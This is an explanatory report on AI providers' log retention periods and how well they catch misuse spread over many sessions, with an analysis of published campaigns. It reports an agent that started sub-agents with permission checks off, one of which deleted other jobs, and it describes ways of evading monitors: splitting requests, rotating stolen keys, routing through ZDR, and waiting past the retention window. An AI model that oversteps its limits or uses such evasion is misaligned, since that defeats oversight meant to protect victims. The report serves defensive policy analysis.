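# How Long AI Usage Logs Must Be Kept to Catch Slow Misuse Spread over Many Sessions

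## What is in a usage log, and why does its age matter?

A usage log is any record an AI provider keeps of how people use its service. It may hold users' messages and the model's replies, technical details of each connection, or scores that an automated system computed from the text. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use these logs partly to find customers who use the models for fraud, hacking or other harm. They delete most of the text after a set time, called the retention period, because thieves could steal stored conversations and courts could demand them. The right retention period is hard to choose mainly because of slow multi-session misuse, in which someone spreads harmful use over many sessions, days or accounts so that each part looks ordinary.

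In an invented case, a user asks an AI service on day 1 which security weaknesses researchers have published in a certain company's payroll software. On day 22, in a new conversation, the same user asks how remote-access tools work and which security products detect them. Network administrators routinely ask both kinds of question, and neither warrants review on its own, but the two together do when the user has no tie to the company. The case adapts an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

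A filter that examines each exchange and then discards it cannot connect an exchange on day 1 with one on day 22. But many business customers have asked for zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering a request. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the older safeguards for these customers screen requests one by one.

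Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, ran three automated detectors on the same 336 test scenarios. A detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. Another picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, judged them together, and caught 72%. Their own design, which keeps a running record of what each user has obtained, caught 75%. The session-by-session detector missed many attacks, but 96.2% of its alarms were correct. Harmless and harmful scenarios were about equally common in the test, however, and a larger share of alarms would be false in real traffic, where attackers are rare. The test is good evidence that memory across sessions helps, but it did not vary the time between sessions, so it doesn't show how many days of memory a provider needs.

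### The kinds of record

Memory can take several forms, ranging roughly from most to least sensitive based on how much of a conversation an outsider could reconstruct from each.

The most detailed logs contain the full text of conversations. OpenAI states that its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, along with material derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Only the full text lets a reviewer see exactly what the model supplied, or search for something nobody had thought to look for when the conversation took place. In the invented case, a reviewer with both questions could check whether they concern the same company, but still could not tell who typed them or why, because a security tester under contract and a burglar can write the same sentence.

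A summary is shorter and can leave out names and business details, but a person or program has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. "Asked about published weaknesses in payroll software" would preserve the clue from day 1, while "asked about software maintenance" would lose it. Isak and Dressman raise this objection to compressed histories in general, because a fragment that looks harmless today may matter only in combination with another that arrives weeks later.

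Embeddings and hashes replace the words with numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A detector can compare it with descriptions of known kinds of attack, but a reviewer cannot read it as a conversation. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact text. An earlier version of Anthropic's ZDR terms described keeping hashed prompts for a limited time to recognise ones customers had submitted before, for speed rather than safety. An ordinary hash would reveal the same prompt arriving from ten accounts, but it would not connect two different questions on days 1 and 22, or even near-copies of one prompt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one works, and each variation has a different hash.

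A classifier score is an automated system's numerical rating of how likely an exchange is to break the rules. Scores take little space and contain no text, and Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for ZDR customers. Microsoft uses classifiers' severity ratings in a separate search for recurring abuse in its Azure OpenAI service. But both questions in the invented case would score low, and an ordinary administrator could produce the same two scores in a week. A running score, which is a suspicion total that a system updates after each session without rereading old text, has the same problem.

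Isak and Dressman propose keeping a checklist, written by experts, of the components that each kind of attack requires. They argue that this is better than carrying forward a single number, in which a few telling exchanges disappear among many harmless ones. Once a user has obtained a component, the system ticks that entry and never unticks it, so the checklist could hold a trace of day 1 long after the provider deleted the text. However, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge, it covers only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts. And because ticks never expire, an honest security engineer who uses the service for years might gather many of them, so a checklist of this kind probably needs an expiry date as well.

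Metadata includes the time of use, the network address, the key or password that opened the connection, and the payment method, but not the content. OpenAI classes account, usage and billing information as "system data", separate from what customers write. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), which concerns ordinary business software, gives an example of what such records can show. Someone working from a single point of origin tests logins on many different accounts, with only a handful of attempts at each. Each account seems normal on its own, so a detector can find the attack only by counting how many accounts that origin has tried. The paper also suggests comparing an account with its own past to catch slow intruders, but leaves open whether this works in practice. Metadata also helps detect stolen passwords and keys, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards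 with our customers* describes as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. In the invented case, metadata would show two visits from one address but nothing about payroll software.

The last kind of record is a link between accounts, which is the provider's inference that one person or group runs several of them. If the user had asked the two questions from separate accounts, the provider would need such a link to connect them, however much text it had stored. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation on online platforms, cautions that disposable or unlinkable identities may leave no usable signal. However, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that running many accounts takes effort and can itself look abnormal. Links contain less conversation than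 any other record described here, but a mistaken one attaches a stranger's history to an innocent customer.

### Sessions, accounts, keys and organisations

Each of these records belongs to some unit of activity, and a detector that uses the wrong unit will miss the pair no matter how far back the log goes.

A session is one continuous stretch of use, often a single conversation. In raw server records, a session may be only a convention for grouping records. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on intrusions into cloud storage, groups records that share a network address, access key, user identity and storage location into a session, which ends after 15 idle minutes. An account is a registration with the provider and can contain years of sessions. An organisation is a business customer, with many employees and projects under one contract.

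An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. One key may belong to one programmer, or to an app with a hundred thousand users. If a question about software weaknesses and a later one about remote access both come through the app, they suggest misuse only if the same person asked both. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore asks app makers to send a "safety identifier", a scrambled version of each user's name or email address. Anthropic and Meta accept similar identifiers, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them, and it lets apps send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. Such a visitor could return on day 22 under a new ID, and the provider would treat the two visits as coming from different people.

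The unit also determines whom a block affects. OpenAI can block a single identifier after a clear violation, but after repeated violations the whole organisation can lose access. If the violations were made with a stolen key, the organisation under suspicion is itself a victim.

ZDR follows these boundaries too. Anthropic grants it to individual organisations, and OpenAI also allows different settings for different projects within one organisation. So a company could have a full log for one project and no stored text for another, with one of the two questions asked in each.

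### What the age of a record decides

The retention period differs from the detection window, which is the stretch of past activity that a detection system can examine together. A provider might store text for 30 days but compare only one day of it at a time, and so miss the pair even while both questions were still stored. Anthropic argues that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", and describes its newest system as analysing "a rolling window of traffic", but its announcement doesn't give the window's length. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes a post by Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, that "anomalous activity is much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". A window of hours or days would suit a fast attack but would miss two questions asked three weeks apart.

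Providers consult old records for three purposes. The first is live detection, or spotting a campaign while it runs, which works only if some trace of the earlier activity still exists when the later activity arrives. The second is investigation. Starting from an alert or a victim's complaint, investigators reconstruct what the person asked, what the model supplied and which other accounts took part. The third is retrospective search, in which providers check old records, including those of users nobody had suspected, for a pattern discovered only later.

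Continuing the invented case shows how the three differ. The user breaks into the company's network on day 25. The company discovers the break-in on day 45 and asks the AI provider for help. In another version, the company notices nothing, but on day 150 security researchers describe a series of similar break-ins, and the provider searches its logs for the same pairing of questions. The table assumes that the provider stores the full text and that no automated system has marked either question for longer storage.

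| Retention period | Live detection on day 22 | Investigation on day 45 | Retrospective search on day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Only the remote-access question remains | Nothing remains | Nothing remains |
| 30 days | Both questions remain | Only the remote-access question remains | Nothing remains |
| 180 days | Both questions remain | Both questions remain | Both questions remain |

Thirty days is long enough for live detection here because the two questions are 21 days apart, but it would be too short if they were five weeks apart. The 30-day log is nearly useless to an investigator on day 45, because it contains only one of the questions, which any administrator might ask, and nothing to connect it to. Even the 180-day log keeps both questions only until day 181.

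Security specialists call the period between an intruder's first access and discovery "dwell time". In this case it is 20 days, from day 25 to day 45, but the investigator needs 44 days of records because the preparation began before the break-in. A provider that kept logs only for a typical dwell time would therefore lose the beginning of many campaigns.

Providers often make an exception to these limits by keeping flagged content, the exchanges that an automated system has marked for review, longer than the rest. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, for example, allows up to two years. If a detector connects the two questions on day 22 and the provider saves both, the investigation on day 45 can proceed even under a 30-day rule. The exception doesn't help if the detector fails to connect them, which is the case retrospective search is meant to handle.

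Different purposes can also require different records. Live detection may need only scores or a checklist, which a provider could keep for months after deleting the text. An investigator usually wants the text itself, and a retrospective search for a new pattern needs it, because no one would have computed a score for a pattern not yet known. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia observes that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. Gogia sees the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic as one over how much raw content to keep beyond the alert. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer investigates with its own records. Under that system, the customer's retention period matters as much as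 the provider's.

A provider can log a request only if it passes through the provider's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on a private machine, which leaves the developer with no log. If the user had put the remote-access question to such a model, the AI service would hold only the question from day 1, whatever its retention period. A hosting firm that runs the model for customers may keep records, but the developer doesn't own them. Businesses also have legitimate reasons to use open models. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are turning to them because they want guaranteed control of their data. Longer retention could push more users to open models and so shrink the share of AI use that any provider can monitor.

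## How long do AI companies keep logs now?

AI companies usually keep text that business customers send through an API, the connection that lets a company's own software use a model, for up to 30 days. They often keep chat app conversations much longer, until the user deletes them. They can keep flagged content for years. For most of its own models, Google stores nothing for abuse monitoring until a customer's activity looks suspicious.

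The table gives the periods that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, listed in late 2026.

| Product | Ordinary text | Flagged text | Classifier scores | Text kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | None without permission |
| Claude workplace apps | Until deleted by the customer, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | None without permission |
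| Claude consumer apps | Until deleted by the user, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | Up to 5 years if the user allows it |
| Anthropic's most capable models, business use | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for flagged chats | None without permission |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for most features | Longer if needed to prevent harm; no fixed limit | Up to 30 days | None unless the customer opts in |
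| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Up to 90 days | No period given | None |
| Google Cloud, "Google Frontier Models" | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | No period given | None |
| Google Cloud, newest Claude and GPT models | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | No period given | None |

These periods are defaults, and Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to keep text longer when the law requires it. Anthropic may also keep text longer to combat violations of its rules, and OpenAI may do so to protect its services or other people from harm.

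### Anthropic's layers

Anthropic deletes API text within 30 days of receiving or generating it. In its chat apps, a conversation stays until the user deletes it. It then disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage systems within 30 days. The users with the most reason to want short retention can therefore get it by deleting their conversations. If the user in the invented payroll case worked in the app and never deleted anything, Anthropic might still have both questions a year later. A more careful user would delete the first conversation on day 1, and Anthropic would erase it by about day 31 unless a classifier had flagged it.

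If a classifier flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same limits for consumers. The seven-year period is of limited use against slow misuse because Anthropic states it only for flagged chats. Neither of the payroll questions would be flagged on its own, so neither would leave a score that could be kept for seven years.

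Anthropic has changed these periods before. Its *Data input controls and audit*, an undated page of earlier terms, set a 90-day limit for flagged business text, about an eighth of today's limit. It also set a seven-year period for safety scores in all products, without restricting this to flagged chats. Consumer text had a 90-day limit unless a classifier flagged it or the user requested otherwise.

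The longest period for ordinary text applies to consumers who let Anthropic train models on their chats. Anthropic may keep that text for up to five years in "de-identified" form, meaning without details that identify the person. The training setting covers only chats that the user starts or resumes after switching it on, and never incognito chats. These records still contain what people wrote, but they are probably of little use for finding slow misuse, because removing the user's identity also removes the easiest way to connect one person's sessions.

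### Logging that starts with suspicion

Google keeps logs for 90 days, compared with 30 at the other companies, but it doesn't log everything. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log customers' prompts only if automated classifiers detect suspicious activity. Authorised employees can then read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. In the payroll case, the first question would not trigger any logging, so Google would have nothing to compare the second one with on day 22. A 30-day log of everything is better for catching slow misuse than a 90-day log that begins only when a classifier first flags something. By default, Google also exempts customers from this logging if they have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of using its standard online terms.

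Google has separate terms for its "Google Frontier Models", which so far include only a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Under these terms, Google may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, whether or not it suspects misuse. Its software analyses patterns of use and breaks the text into "anonymized shingles". A shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words, and two texts that share many shingles are near-copies of each other. Google could therefore use shingles to find near-identical prompts that an ordinary hash would miss, but not to connect a question about payroll software with one about remote access.

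The logs for this model are stored in the customer's own cloud environment, and the frontier terms don't allow Google to have people read them. Google says this arrangement meets its zero data retention (ZDR) standards for customers with a Master Agreement, so a customer can have ZDR in Google's sense and also have a 30-day log. Customers on the standard online terms get less protection, because Google's staff may review prompts that its classifiers flag.

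Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use the newest models from other companies. These models include all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. A customer can avoid the logging only if the model's developer offers zero data retention (ZDR) and approves the customer's project.

OpenAI applies its 30-day limit to classifier outputs as well as text, whereas Anthropic may keep the classifier scores of flagged chats for years after deleting the text. How long OpenAI keeps data also depends on which feature a developer uses. It keeps no abuse log for audio transcription, while conversations saved through its Conversations feature stay until the customer deletes them.

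OpenAI's 30-day log excludes customers with zero data retention (ZDR), but OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer on particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then store exchanges that its classifiers flag and have people read them. As with Google's suspicion-triggered logging, the weakness is that exchanges from before the change are unavailable. OpenAI also notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn an attacker who is the customer, though perhaps not one using a stolen key.

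### The Covered Models rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are a substantial advance over earlier ones and create elevated risk if misused. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with extra safeguards and is generally available. Anthropic added version 5.1 of both on 31 August and version 5.2 of both on 9 November.

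The rule requires prompts and responses to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud gives 30 days as the maximum for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so in practice unflagged text is kept for about 30 days. The rule removed an exemption but did not change the standard period, so nothing changed for consumers or for businesses on standard terms, whose text Anthropic was already keeping.

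Anthropic stores the text for customers who connect to it directly. For customers who use the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the text stays in that cloud, although Google's customers must agree to share it with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Customers can keep zero data retention (ZDR) for older models by using them in a separate workspace.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Each view goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes an optional feature that reports these views to the customer, with a signed record that the customer can check independently. On Google's platform, authorised Google employees may also assess flagged prompts.

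Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. Flagged text falls under the general two-year limit, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

The rule now has a temporary exception. Eligible business customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for internal applications. The exception lasts until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud, is available to them. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend the exception to their own business customers. Anthropic still screens each request as it arrives and can withdraw the exception, for instance after misuse.

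This exception is hard to reconcile with one reason for the rule, which is to catch thieves who use a business customer's stolen credentials. A large bank's staff may be unlikely to attack anyone, but a thief could steal the bank's credentials too. While the exception lasts, Anthropic stores no text from these customers that it could search for a theft that shows up only over many requests.

### Why 30 days?

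Anthropic's published reasons support keeping text for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. Anthropic cites attacks that try hundreds of variations of one prompt, and larger campaigns such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion. Software can send hundreds of variations in an hour, so keeping text for a day or two would probably be enough to catch most prompt-variation attacks. An espionage campaign might last more than a month.

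rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on Anthropic's 186-page assessment of its own risks, adds some evidence from practice. Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is better support for retention than a hypothetical case. But to choose between 7, 30 and 90 days, one would also need to know how far apart the telling requests were, and the commentary does not report that.

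The risk assessment also describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged. The employee gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended job on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but cannot confirm it without a log.

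A second incident bears more directly on how long logs are kept. From May 2025 until April 2026, contractors who rate Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. The setting that caused this also turned off the recording of classifier flags. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it ran a new classifier over transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorised safety testing, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

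That search was retrospective, and a 30-day log would have covered only about an eleventh of the period. The episode shows that a fault in live detection can go unnoticed for much longer than 30 days, in which case the provider has no flagged content to search either. It does not show that Anthropic should keep everyone's text for a year, because the contractors were not ordinary customers.

Anthropic took some reassurance from the view that meaningful help with a biological weapon would require repeated interaction over weeks. If that is right, keeping logs for only a few days would be too short to catch this misuse. But "weeks" could mean three or ten, and 30 days of logs would cover three weeks but not ten.

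Anthropic may have better evidence that it has not published. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, Anthropic reports completing a "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Leadership received the report on 29 March 2026, ten weeks before the Covered Models rule took effect. Anthropic has also released a white paper, which JetStream Security identifies in its *AI Advisory* as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. Anthropic recommends the paper for information on threats to the retained data and on privacy controls, which concern how to protect logs rather than how long to keep them.

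No provider appears to have published how its detection rates change with the length of log history searched. Such figures would show, for example, how many known misuse campaigns a detector finds with 7, 30 and 90 days of history, and how many innocent customers it flags each time. OpenAI does not state how much history it searches in its preview of Private Safety Processing, its system for monitoring zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers.

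A provider that deletes ordinary text after 30 days would also have trouble producing these figures. It could test a 90-day window only on the text it still had, most of which would come from users a detector had already flagged. The test would therefore miss the campaigns that a longer window might newly reveal. Saved conversations in chat apps could supply some of the missing text, but not from attackers who use the API or delete their chats.

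The simplest explanation for the 30-day period is that it was already the default. Anthropic's earlier terms set the same limit for business text, and OpenAI uses it for abuse logs. OpenAI also keeps the compliance logs it offers large customers for 30 days, and it advises customers who want a longer history to download the logs continuously. Anthropic could bring its ZDR customers under an existing system by requiring 30 days for Covered Models. The company expected the change to be unpopular and possibly costly, which suggests that it thought the safety benefit was real. But that doesn't explain why it chose 30 days, because it would have had the same reason to expect complaints about 20 or 60.

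Even if a provider chooses its retention period well, it may examine only a small part of the log. In its own internal traffic, according to rud.is, Anthropic monitors 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other API traffic in which a model uses tools. These are not the rates for customers. If a provider sampled customers' exchanges independently at 0.2%, it would have about a four in a million chance of examining both payroll questions, no matter how long it kept them.

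Providers have a reason to keep some of these details secret. Anthropic says it redacts parts of its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the undisclosed length of Anthropic's monitoring window affects what an attacker could hide by spacing activity out. An attacker who knew the window was ten days could wait eleven. But secrecy helps only within the retention period, which Anthropic publishes. Anyone who reads its help pages can already work out that waiting 31 days between requests will usually be enough.

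## How long do real misuse campaigns on AI services last?

Known campaigns range from break-ins lasting a few hours to operations lasting two or three months. The lengths Anthropic reports are usually a month or less. No attacker in the cases below is known to have waited 31 days between requests to outlast the logs, but an attacker that patient would also be the hardest to find.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They involve hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons software, risky biology and distillation (training one model on another's answers, in these cases without permission). OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish findings on misuse, but Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*,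 notes that Anthropic analyses its cases in more depth than OpenAI does. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new and says they aren't typical.

The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A blank cell means Anthropic doesn't give the information.

| Operation | Time reported | Volume | Accounts or keys | What led to discovery |
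|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals rob a software company | Hours | | | |
| Criminals copy login tokens for over 40 companies | About 34 hours | Over 2,100 sets of tokens | | |
| Criminals attack AI companies | About 4 days | About 30 companies | | |
| Reseller shares one account among customers, including a virus researcher | Days | Tens of thousands of messages | 1 | |
| Criminals use a stolen key for further attacks | About 3 weeks | | 1 key | |
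| Activist hacks European political groups | 1 month | 42 targets | Several stolen keys | |
| Researcher plans bird flu experiments | Several weeks | Thousands of messages | | |
| Freelancers write software for attack drones | From mid-May 2026, no end date | | 9, of which 8 did only ordinary work | Internal investigation |
| Platform gives virologists covert access | From May 2026 or earlier, continuing after a ban | Dozens of researchers | | Classifier blocked a request |
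| Dating apps pass off AI as real people | Observed for 2 weeks | About 2.36 million messages | | |
| Xiaomi distils Claude | Observed for 20 days | Over 400,000 requests | Over 1,500 | |
| Alibaba distils Claude | Observed between May and July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Over 3,500 at the peak | |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | | At least 1,500 headlines | 29 | Internal investigation |
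| Political posts in Kenya | | Batches of 50 posts | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | | Daily output | 1 | Tip from outside investigators |
| Russian espionage | | Over 20 targets | | |
| Chinese state espionage, 2025 | | About 30 targets | | Sustained activity |

Most entries in the discovery column are empty or vague. Outsiders were the first to notice two of the propaganda operations. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, tipped Anthropic off about the Central African one, and OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to the Kenyan one. Anthropic attributes many other discoveries to "internal investigations" but doesn't give the most useful figure, which is how much history its staff or detectors needed.

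### Break-ins that take hours

Criminals who direct AI agents can finish a break-in within a day. Anthropic links several of the fastest cases to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In the 34-hour theft of login tokens, AI agents did nearly all the work. Either attack would fit within a two-day detection window, so keeping the text longer would not have helped stop them, though reading it sooner might have.

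These are the lengths of single break-ins, however. The same collective took an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations and keep building an online shop for stolen payment cards. The series therefore lasted weeks, although a single break-in took only hours. The longer figure is more useful to an AI provider because the later attacks all went through one customer's key.

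Another criminal group found a method that worked against an AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 such companies in about four days. The group had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. Anthropic doesn't date those intrusions, so the four days cover only the last episode.

The length of the 2025 espionage campaign is unknown. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

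Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 because its activity was so sustained. During a ten-day investigation, it mapped the operation and banned accounts. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign and mentions only that Claude kept its working context across sessions spanning several days.

### Campaigns that last weeks or months

An activist working alone attacked European political parties and media for a month in spring 2026, using only stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, the activist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 targets. The activist's software rotated among the keys and mixed the attacks with the owners' normal traffic, so monitoring one key would have captured only a fraction of the campaign.

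The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about designing, analyzing and writing up experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. The length of the exchange fits the view that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction, but this is one case, and Anthropic doesn't allege that the researcher meant harm.

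In another biology case, a researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national programme wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. Quarterly reports are about 90 days apart, so a 30-day log would never have held more than one of them. But the researcher used Claude for several projects, so there was other activity to find between reports.

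Some groups keep their own records of a campaign, so they don't depend on the provider's records. Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. They could stop work and later resume where they left off, and parts of the operation continued while they were away. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible security flaws in one month.

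The group's saved notes preserve a record of its work for longer than a provider that deletes text after 30 days. But when the group loads those notes into a new session, the prompt contains traces of the earlier work, which a detector could find without any old logs. For example, an influence operation that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates began hundreds of sessions with the same mission statement. Anthropic found that such instruction files often recur almost word for word, so a comparison like Google's shingles would probably catch them.

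Other actors spread their plans over several sessions. A weapons group in Yemen divided its work so that no single session revealed the purpose. When an Iranian actor writing malicious software made direct requests, Claude refused nine out of ten, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when the actor broke the work into pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Slow misuse over multiple sessions does occur, but Anthropic gives no figures for the gaps between those sessions, so we can't tell from these cases whether a week of history would have been enough to connect them.

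The length of a campaign can differ greatly from the detection window it requires. One Chinese operation fed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into Claude and turned them into briefings on dissidents for government officials. Even if it had gone on for a year, any single week would have shown the pattern. The invented payroll case is a much shorter campaign of two questions, but detecting it requires a three-week window. Daily propaganda and surveillance work is therefore weak evidence for long retention, however long it lasts, unless investigators want to know everything the operators produced.

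### Many accounts with little from each

Large operations often spread their requests over many accounts as well as many days. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days. That is about 13 requests per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily send. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. These figures are averages, so some accounts must have been busier.

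In such cases, a few days of logs can contain plenty of evidence if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator is a small-scale example, in which a program asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines and three invented stories. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, spread over 29 accounts. That is an average of three or four batches per account.

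The age of an account also doesn't show how long a campaign lasted. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had two main pools of accounts for distilling Claude. Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, so the campaign lasted longer than thousands of its accounts. The Russian freelancers who wrote drone software had accounts that were older than their campaign. They opened their nine accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the weapons project only in mid-May. Logs from before the project would have added months of ordinary freelance work.

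The largest published sample also uses accounts as its unit, so a person with 29 accounts could appear 29 times. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified 13,873 observed actions using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, but they don't report how long each account had been active.

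In 574 of the 832 accounts in the sample, or 69%, the user sought help developing tools such as malicious software. Only 54 used AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. This suggests that much of what an AI provider could observe happens while people are preparing an attack, as in the payroll case.

Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and the median account in their sample used 16 different techniques. Someone who asked two harmless-looking questions three weeks apart would probably not have been included.

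### A platform that used ZDR to hide

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which in this case meant altering a mosquito-borne virus to give it new or stronger properties. The classifier, which checks each request separately, blocked every related exchange. Anthropic investigated further because the scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute.

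The investigators found that such requests normally came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. These scientists worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so the platform routed their traffic through the United States. It also used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide the content.

The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through grey-market resellers and fake accounts outside the ZDR channel. In this work they described the academic researchers as customers sensitive to blocked requests. They built a fallback that sent a competitor's model any requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't explain which records revealed which facts, but records of the developers' own use probably exposed much of what ZDR concealed about the researchers' use.

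Anthropic banned all the accounts involved that month, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, while the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention (ZDR).

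The developer then changed the platform so that biology questions went to other companies' more permissive models. Before releasing the change, the developer tested it with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, after the developer presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

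The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone involved in the research intended to make a weapon. The evasion is much clearer, because Anthropic was still banning accounts it linked to the platform when it published the case on 10 September. This suggests that the operation continued for more than three months after it was discovered. Anthropic does not say how long the operation had run before May.

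The case is better evidence against offering ZDR to customers whose users are unknown than for keeping logs much longer than 30 days. The operator returned so quickly that a 30-day log would have included activity from before and after the ban. Anthropic lacked the text that went through ZDR partners, and a longer retention period wouldn't have helped because no one had stored that text. A longer log of the other accounts might have shown when the platform started and how many people had used it.

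### Why campaigns look shorter than they were

Published cases include only campaigns that someone caught. Martin points out that Anthropic gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects, so outsiders can't tell what share of the caught campaigns it has described.

Deleting records can also make campaigns look shorter than they were. If a provider deletes ordinary text after 30 days and discovers a campaign on its 120th day, it can read only the text from days 91 to 120. Unless a classifier flagged something earlier, the campaign will appear to have lasted 30 days.

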